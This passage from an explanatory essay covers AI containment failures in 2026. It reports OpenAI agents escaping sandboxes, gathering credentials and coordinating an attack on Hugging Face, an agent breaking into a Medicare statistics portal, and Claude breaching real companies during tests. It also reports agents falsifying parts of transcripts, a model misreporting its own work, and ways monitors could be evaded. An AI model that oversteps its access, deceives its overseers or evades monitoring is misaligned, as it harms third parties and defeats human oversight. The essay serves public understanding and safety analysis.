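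Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face had not seen, so their explanation is probably the better one. But they had six days on OpenAI's premises to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published report.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that the group might find useful. This is a small real example of a prediction from the older arguments about loss of control, relayed by Sotala and Yampolskiy, that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same resources. The agents also influenced one another. One recognised that it had no authority to attack a real company and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others read the message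 board, judged the activity unethical and refused to join.

OpenAI's second explanation is that it ran these tests without the safeguards of its commercial products and without its monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after the event, when it knew what to look for.

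Third, staff had seen warnings. In late May, one team noticed that agents in training were using the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. They repaired the service and cleared the message board without realising what it meant, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several signs. The details come from OpenAI. The outside investigators did not examine how the company had handled the warnings, because that was outside their remit.

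### Medicare and the Anthropic tests

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and test runs and found another case. In June, during an internal evaluation, it had asked an agent to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

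The agent read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the portal mostly holds spending statistics, and neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. The same article describes the incident as the first known breach of a government network by an AI system. The direct harm was slight, but the task was far more ordinary than ExploitGym, and nobody had asked this agent to attack anything.

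Anthropic's incidents began with human error in setting up the tests. An outside company, Irregular, was running exercises in which Anthropic's model, Claude, had to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that neither company had known about the connection. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six, involving three versions of Claude, in which the model had broken into real organisations.

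In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it. In the last case, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise.

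*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. No model had tried to escape, and all had false information about where they were. Anthropic's explanation is mostly convincing, but it does not fully cover the first case, in which Claude continued the attack after recognising that the system was probably real. In some runs it reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise. The model in the last case stopped in a similar situation, so a different response was possible.

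*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of unauthorised access in September. There are probably more to find. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which the leading companies' agents fabricated results, escaped from a test or did something their users did not want.

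### How long it took to find out

The table shows how long it took each developer to discover what its models had done, and how long it took the public to learn of it. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Incident | Act | Developer discovered it | Public disclosure | Act to discovery | Act to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | Late May, by one team | By 26 August | A few days at most | Up to 92 days |
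| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Up to 54 days | 97 days |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days from the start | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |

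The figures for Anthropic are ranges because its earliest incident is dated only to April. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. Another 29 passed before OpenAI told the responsible Australian agency, and 14 more before the prime minister announced the breach. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for public tips, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

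Anthropic was much quicker once it began its review on 23 July. It found all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) adds that two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

Each discovery also depended on an earlier one. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI learned of its own part after the agents turned to OpenAI's systems and set off an alert there. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its records, and OpenAI's further review uncovered the Medicare breach. Records were available in the Anthropic and Medicare cases, but nobody had examined them for this kind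 of behaviour. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on who has looked and is a poor guide to how often confinement fails.

### Failures of principle or of execution?

Most of the failures came from poor execution. Anthropic and its partner could have checked whether the test machines were online. OpenAI could have run the monitors it already had, put the software service behind its own barrier, as Lampson's condition requires, and stopped the test in June. None of these measures required a scientific advance. Running the test on computers with no route at all to the internet would have protected Hugging Face, even from agents trying to attack it.

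The comparison with biology supports part of this conclusion. Anthropic's open connection resembles the drains at Pirbright, a neglected part of the building that everyone assumed was secure. Unlike microbes, however, OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses, and they found flaws in software that OpenAI had tested and the software's developers believed was sound. A barrier that is adequate against accidents may therefore not stop a system that keeps trying different ways through it.

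Confinement is harder with many agents, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox, the chance that at least one would escape would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. The real agents were not independent, since any that found a way out could tell the others. If the hundredfold improvement from the ChatGPT safeguards had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. So few agents might never have organised an attack, but one would have been enough to find a flaw.

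A developer can respond by adding barriers. If an agent has to get past three, and each fails one time in ten, all three fail only one time in a thousand, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for this reason and has begun to build stricter isolation. Monitoring adds another layer, but it depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

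Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Developers test dangerous abilities so that they can decide how to protect the public, and the most informative test uses the model at full strength, with its safeguards off and the tools it needs. Tighter isolation can make such a test safer, but it may also make it less realistic. This conflict is sharper for agents in everyday use. Full isolation would have kept the Medicare agent out of the portal, but also cut it off from most of the public information it was supposed to find. For that kind of work, the developer has to rely on the agent to respect access restrictions or on a monitor to stop it in time.

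Both companies can adopt better confinement without a vote or treaty, and they have strong reasons to do so after these embarrassments. The obstacle is that it slows research. OpenAI acknowledged that its first emergency controls had this effect, and it also paused some training and locked away the weights of the model involved. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the most severe alarms go off, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the old arrangements, the agents kept going for another week after the alert of 27 June and stopped only when they had overloaded the service they were using.

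## Keeping model weights and methods inside the laboratory

A sandbox restrains only the copy of a model that runs inside it. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers without a sandbox or monitoring. Containment is meant to keep both the weights and the developer's methods from leaving the laboratory.

### What a thief gains

Developers guard against misuse of a commercial model with filters that block dangerous requests, programs that watch for misuse, and staff who can close a user's account. None of these safeguards apply to a stolen copy of the weights, because the thief can run it on other computers. The stolen model would still have its training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove most of that by training the model further. The developer cannot repair the stolen copy or switch it off, and recovering it would achieve little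 because the thief can make more copies.

The standard work on preventing the theft of weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). It explains that weights deserve more protection than anything else a developer owns because they combine the results of all the data, ideas and computing that went into a model. Someone who steals them pays only to run the model, not to train it. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

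Weights are also easier to guard than ideas such as a model's design, which an engineer can carry away in their head. The file for a frontier model takes up terabytes, so moving it takes time and somebody may notice. Most employees can do their work without reading the whole file.

The harm from stolen weights depends partly on who steals them, because running a large model still takes expensive chips. A criminal gang might be able to run a few copies, while a government with its own data centres could run thousands and use them to improve its AI research.

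### Five levels of security

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then described the security level a developer would need against each class. Each level includes the protections of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|
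| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
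| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. SL4 should stop the kind of operation that a leading agency can mount more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant to protect the few targets that a powerful state wants most. If governments come to see AI as decisive in war, the best models will be among those targets.

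In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It did not think existing products and ordinary industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It expected that developers would need help from national security agencies and that some of the work might take years.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few tens of people. The levels are therefore informed judgements, and nobody has measured how often a laboratory at each level would resist the attackers it is supposed to stop.

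### Where the laboratories stand

Outsiders can only estimate a developer's security level, because a full description of its defences would help attackers. The evidence from 2025 suggests that the level was fairly modest. *Security*, a talk from May 2025, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 rules out.

In its published standard in 2025, Anthropic promised strong protection for its more capable models against most attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. This is close to RAND's description of SL3. Anthropic did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders or a state that singled it out.

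One critic doubted that the company met even this standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights must be in many of those companies' data centres. The critic thought these were probably ordinary data centres, where Anthropic could not see who had physical access to the machines. This is an inference from where Claude is sold, and Anthropic may have checked its partners' controls more thoroughly than outsiders can tell. Still, selling a model widely means running it in many places, which makes its weights harder to secure.

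Anthropic now also treats security as a protection against the model itself, which might be able to copy its own weights to an outside computer without a human thief. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security and sandboxing among the measures that block harm from models used inside the company.

In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described further security work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make the weights harder to steal, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and is gradually replacing other companies' software with its own. RAND's requirements for SL5 include both isolation and strict limits on outside software, so Anthropic is at least moving in that direction.

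The number 18,000 is harder to interpret. Anthropic did a lot of work and had a lot to fix, but the number doesn't measure how serious the flaws were or how many remain. Isolated training protects a model only until the company offers it to customers. RAND said in 2024 that developers would need new technology to serve customers at SL5, such as specialised hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers.

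Others are trying to make SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, practical. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements for AI data centres. Writers who had worked on RAND's levels have proposed a national effort to reach SL5, in a paper published by the think tank IFP.

The main obstacle to adoption is that a company pays for better security while much of the benefit goes to others. Anthropic has called for security "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". But *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies have strong incentives to do little more than they do now, and finds no sign that the government will force them to do more. At the higher levels, security slows researchers down, and a company in a race will be reluctant to accept the delay unless its competitors do too.

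### Leaks, publication and people

Capability can leave a laboratory in ways that security against theft does little to prevent. The developer may publish the weights, employees may take methods to a new job, or a competitor may train its own model to imitate the answers of the developer's model.

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a copy where anyone could download it. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then many people had them. Nobody needed to break into Meta's computers, because Meta had shared the weights with many outsiders and any one of them could release a copy.

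RAND calls such leaks irreversible and identifies at least one other possible case, involving a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. No known disaster followed the LLaMA leak, and Meta deliberately published the weights of the next version. But this is weak evidence about today's models, because LLaMA could do far less.

Methods are harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one, so computer security alone cannot protect them.

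Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means letting each person learn only what their work requires. They describe five levels of security, as for weights. The lower two mostly extend what companies already do. The third adds formal classification of secrets and checks on staff. Stopping highly capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

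Researchers find mistakes and new ideas partly by talking to people on other projects, and many would leave a company that restricted this. That might be an advantage to someone who wants AI progress to slow down, but secrecy can also delay safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that other companies will adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. A company can try to publish its safety methods and keep the rest secret, although the same technique may improve both safety and capabilities.

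### Imitating a model from its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the replies, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Most of the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic claimed that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, concentrating on reasoning, programming and tool use. Anthropic acknowledged in the same statement that distillation is a widely used and legitimate method.

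In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, against Alibaba. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Anthropic told American senators and White House officials about nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba*, the accounts were used for 28.8 million conversations with Claude in 45 days. Alibaba did not obtain Claude's weights, source code or training data.

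Spread evenly, that comes to about 26 conversations per account per day, which a busy programmer might have. Anthropic would therefore have found it hard to spot the accounts one at a time, and would have had to recognise what they had in common. In September the company raised its estimate. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba between May and July. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice. The daily rate in the later count is about two and a half times as high, but this could reflect better detection as well as more activity.

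The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute and wants government help. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called distillation common practice in the industry and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions. Tian defended the method but did not show that Alibaba had not used it on Claude. Large-scale imitation therefore plausibly took place, but outsiders cannot confirm who was responsible or how much their models improved.

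Imitation is also less complete than theft. The imitator needs a capable model to start from, plus chips and skilled staff, and it learns only what the answers reveal. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say distilled models typically lose them. In April 2026 the three companies began sharing information about suspected imitators through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

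Other defences burden honest customers. Anthropic built protections against distillation into its model Fable 5 and initially hid them, but made them visible after developers protested. Governments have few tools against distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that current American export controls do not cover it when it is unauthorised. A company could prevent distillation by withholding its model, but it would then have nothing to sell. As long as it sells answers to the public, it cannot fully control what buyers learn from them.

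### What secrecy buys

One way to estimate the value of secrecy is to measure how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag behind the best closed models at about four months in 2026. The lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score on Epoch's measure of general ability, which combines the results of many tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared the two kinds of model on cyber tasks alone and found a lag of four to seven months.

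Neither figure isolates the effect of secrecy. Open-weight developers may be behind because they have fewer chips, and some may be as close as they are because they imitate closed models. Standard tests can also overstate the ability of a model trained with such tests in mind. But a lag counted from public release understates the leading companies' advantage if they use stronger models privately. If a company kept a model to itself for three months and open-weight developers matched it four months after release, they would be seven months behind.

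The lag also affects how much a theft is worth. A thief who steals a newly released model gets it only a few months before something similar becomes free to download. If open-weight developers stopped publishing or fell further behind, the thief's lead would last much longer. A state that used the stolen model to speed up its own research could keep an advantage even after the model was out of date.

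A delay of a few months can still be useful if defenders know how to use it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* explains that the company gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws.

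This approach suits software, which people can often repair in weeks. It would help less against a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. It would help very little with alignment if solving it takes decades, as Barnett and Scher fear. Secrecy also has to hold for the whole period, and it may not have for Mythos. Punto Informatico mentions that the White House suspects China has already had access to the model, although using a model is not the same as having its weights.

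### The dispute over open weights

People who publish or rely on open weights see benefits in the spread of capability. A hospital or company can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending private data to anyone. Researchers can examine and alter the model's internal workings, which they usually cannot do through a commercial service. Users also do not depend on a company's decisions about which requests to allow, which is why Hugging Face's staff turned to an open-weight model after the July attack.

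Opponents of publishing model weights argue that it helps criminals as well as researchers. A criminal can remove a model's refusals as easily as a researcher can study them, and nobody can revoke the criminal's access once the weights are downloaded. RAND said in 2024 that developers should decide by asking whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Few people object to publishing a weak model, so the practical disagreement is about which models are too dangerous to publish and who should decide.

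A company that withholds a model's weights can publish them later if the model proves harmless, but it cannot take back the weights of a dangerous model once they are published. OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. The fear proved exaggerated, but waiting did little harm. This is a reason to delay release when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, but not to keep it secret indefinitely, since people go without its benefits while they wait.

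A more political objection is that secrecy concentrates power. Understanding AI suggests that companies may come to keep their best models for themselves. A company that did so could have abilities nobody else had to write software, do research and find flaws in other people's systems. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic alone decided which organisations would get a head start in protecting themselves.

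Defenders of closed weights reply that publication spreads power less than it seems to, because running the largest models takes more chips than most people or small companies can afford. They also argue that giving everyone a model that can cause mass harm is a poor way to make power more equal. Both replies have some force, but neither is a reason for a private company to make the choice. A public body could decide who gets early access to a dangerous model while the weights stayed secret, but this would move the power to the government, which some people would trust even less.

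Secrecy may also hide danger from people who could have warned about it. The public first learned of Mythos in March 2026 because Anthropic had misconfigured one of its systems and exposed internal documents. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed two successors to Mythos 5, and that its staff were already using the stronger one heavily. It also reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". Outsiders could not independently check the model or the estimate.

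The usual reply is that a company can keep its weights secret while letting trusted outsiders examine the model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". This is much better than reading a company's own account, but it gives more people access to sensitive systems, which the higher RAND levels try to limit. Its value to the public also depends on what the evaluators are free to publish.

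## Voluntary pauses by AI companies

A company can pause some of its own work to gain the time it needs to build better sandboxes and tighter security. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so more than once in 2026. An open letter first brought the idea to a wide public in 2023, but no leading company acted on it then.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public, cover all the important developers and be open to outside checks, and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the Apple cofounder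 Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk signed early, and the number of signatures later passed 30,000. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

No leading company announced a pause. In May Google said that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI. Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so it did not violate the letter's terms, but Gemini was the kind of project the signatories wanted to stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though he did not offer this as a concession. According to Inc. Russia, he complained that the letter lacked most of the technical detail and did not explain where a pause was needed.

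Dario Amodei of Anthropic has a different objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models provide a lot of useful evidence about how AI goes wrong, so a delay of even a year or two would now be very valuable.

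The signatories did have a plan for the six months. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outside auditors could check, while governments set up regulators, worked out who was liable for harm and paid for safety research. None of this required a model that could act as an agent. Some of it is only now beginning. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a body for safety standards by early 2027, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Amodei's point holds for alignment research, but it doesn't show that a pause would have been wasted. A pause would also have cost less in 2023, when much less money depended on the next model.

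### What stopped in 2026

The table lists the halts roughly in order. Several involve reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Others involve pre-training, the earlier and more expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities.

| Company and date | What stopped | What went on | Length, and condition for ending |
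|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Work that needed neither | Varied by project, each restarting once it had stricter isolation |
| OpenAI, July to August | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Some other research, under new controls | Two weeks, while staff hardened the research systems and extended monitoring |
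| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller runs and safety tests | Until OpenAI had more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | Other training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Sales of existing models, security testing | 11 days, until OpenAI had tested and repaired its defences |
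| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Further training from the same base model | Permanent for that version |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, longer if safety progress is too slow |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety research with the new model | 14 days after each such model finishes training |

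OpenAI's first halt was an emergency measure. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service that runs the isolated environments used in training. It soon restored the service with many more restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while researchers adapted.

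On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for the wider slowdown: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its own safety policy. The new safeguards also add a lasting computing overhead, as monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers, although this varies a good deal. The largest run was still on hold on 18 August. It restarted on 28 August, according to a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*.

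OpenAI also published figures on its use of chips after it confined a single model, Astra, to more secure research systems on 7 August. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%.

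OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. The figures count chips, not discoveries, so work on weaker models may have advanced the frontier less than work on Astra would have. Still, shutting down a service that nearly all RL training needed reduced the total in July, whereas restricting one model mostly moved the work elsewhere. A pause on one particular model may therefore do little to slow a company down, even if it makes that model safer.

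OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws they found and concluded that no remaining route was easy to use without alerting its monitors. It resumed RL training on 1 October.

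The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access when training restarted. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The company therefore judged for itself that its pause had achieved enough, without outside confirmation.

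GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training OpenAI had paused. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, he said. Altman described the decision to hold the model back as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked it. That description is fair, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI kept the base model for further training. The decision delayed a product but did not stop the research behind it.

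### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described the company's first pauses of the year. The company paused outside cyber evaluations (the kind of exercise in which Claude had broken into real companies) and some of the riskier RL training environments.

The larger step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that pre-training of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports him saying that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. Most of the other halts followed something going wrong. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement,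 says the pause on releases will last until the company is better at detecting misuse.

Because of the delay, dozens of Anthropic engineers who had worked on making models more capable moved to security, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 others were moving, according to UA.News. Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time. Researchers can therefore keep testing ideas for the new model and may have better ones when pre-training starts.

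How much six weeks matters depends on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR studied this for 11 weeks with access to internal data and published its results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic did nothing for six weeks and worked at double the old rate for the rest of the year, it would still make as much progress in that year as it would have made in about 1.8 years at the old rate.

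The 14-day wait is meant to stop each new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Its direct effect is probably small, because researchers can keep using the previous model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, so the previous model may be only a month or two old. If research with it runs at 90% of the speed the new model would allow, a 14-day wait would lose 1.4 days of progress. The wait is more useful for giving people time to examine the new model before it works on anything important, and Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry as a whole.

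### Stopping alone

If the leading AI company pauses alone, it can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over its nearest rival, however long it stops. A pause by the company in second place does not delay the frontier at all. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, both companies improve at the same speed, and the leader stops for six months. The rival catches up after three months and is three months ahead by the end of the pause. The best model in the world is then three months behind where it would have been without the pause.

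When the leading company pauses, its rivals may slow down a little too, because they learn from its published methods and imitate its models. But customers and researchers may leave a company that has paused. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because, by his estimate, only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding models back.

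Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the commercial race before Claude reached the public in March 2023. The delay may have postponed that race by a few months, but it did not prevent it, and OpenAI got the customers.

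Some dangers do shrink when one company stops, however. If OpenAI's agents are attacking other people's servers, switching them off ends the attack whatever Google is doing. Most of the 2026 halts were of this kind, meant to repair a company's own systems before its models did more damage. The argument about lost ground applies to dangers that any developer could cause, such as a widely available model that helps people make biological weapons, or a rival's loss of control over a more capable system. A lone pause reduces those dangers only if others follow or the company uses the time to discover something that makes everyone's models safer.

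### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is defensible because a company with no lead cannot delay the frontier by pausing alone. If it is more careful than its rivals, its absence might also leave less careful companies to set the pace. Later in the year, as Fudan University describes, Anthropic called for the leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown or pause, which follows from the same view.

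But unlike a discretionary pause, the old pledge fixed the condition for stopping before the company knew what it would lose by stopping, and outsiders could hold the company to it. In his November essay, Amodei says that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gives no test for deciding this. Mowshowitz, reviewing the essay, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects he would notice if safe development were impossible and then act on it.

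The policy still contains thresholds, and Anthropic may already have crossed one. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy and her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had probably passed the point the policy calls "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would publish its own assessment. Anthropic's delay began in the same month as METR's report, so the company may have voluntarily done roughly what the old pledge would have required.

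### The employees' letter

In 2026, according to Inc. Russia, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow frontier development if that became necessary. This request is more modest than the one in 2023 because it seeks the means to slow down and leaves open when to use them. The signatories worked for companies that would have to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter. In September, Amodei gave his own plan the same title.

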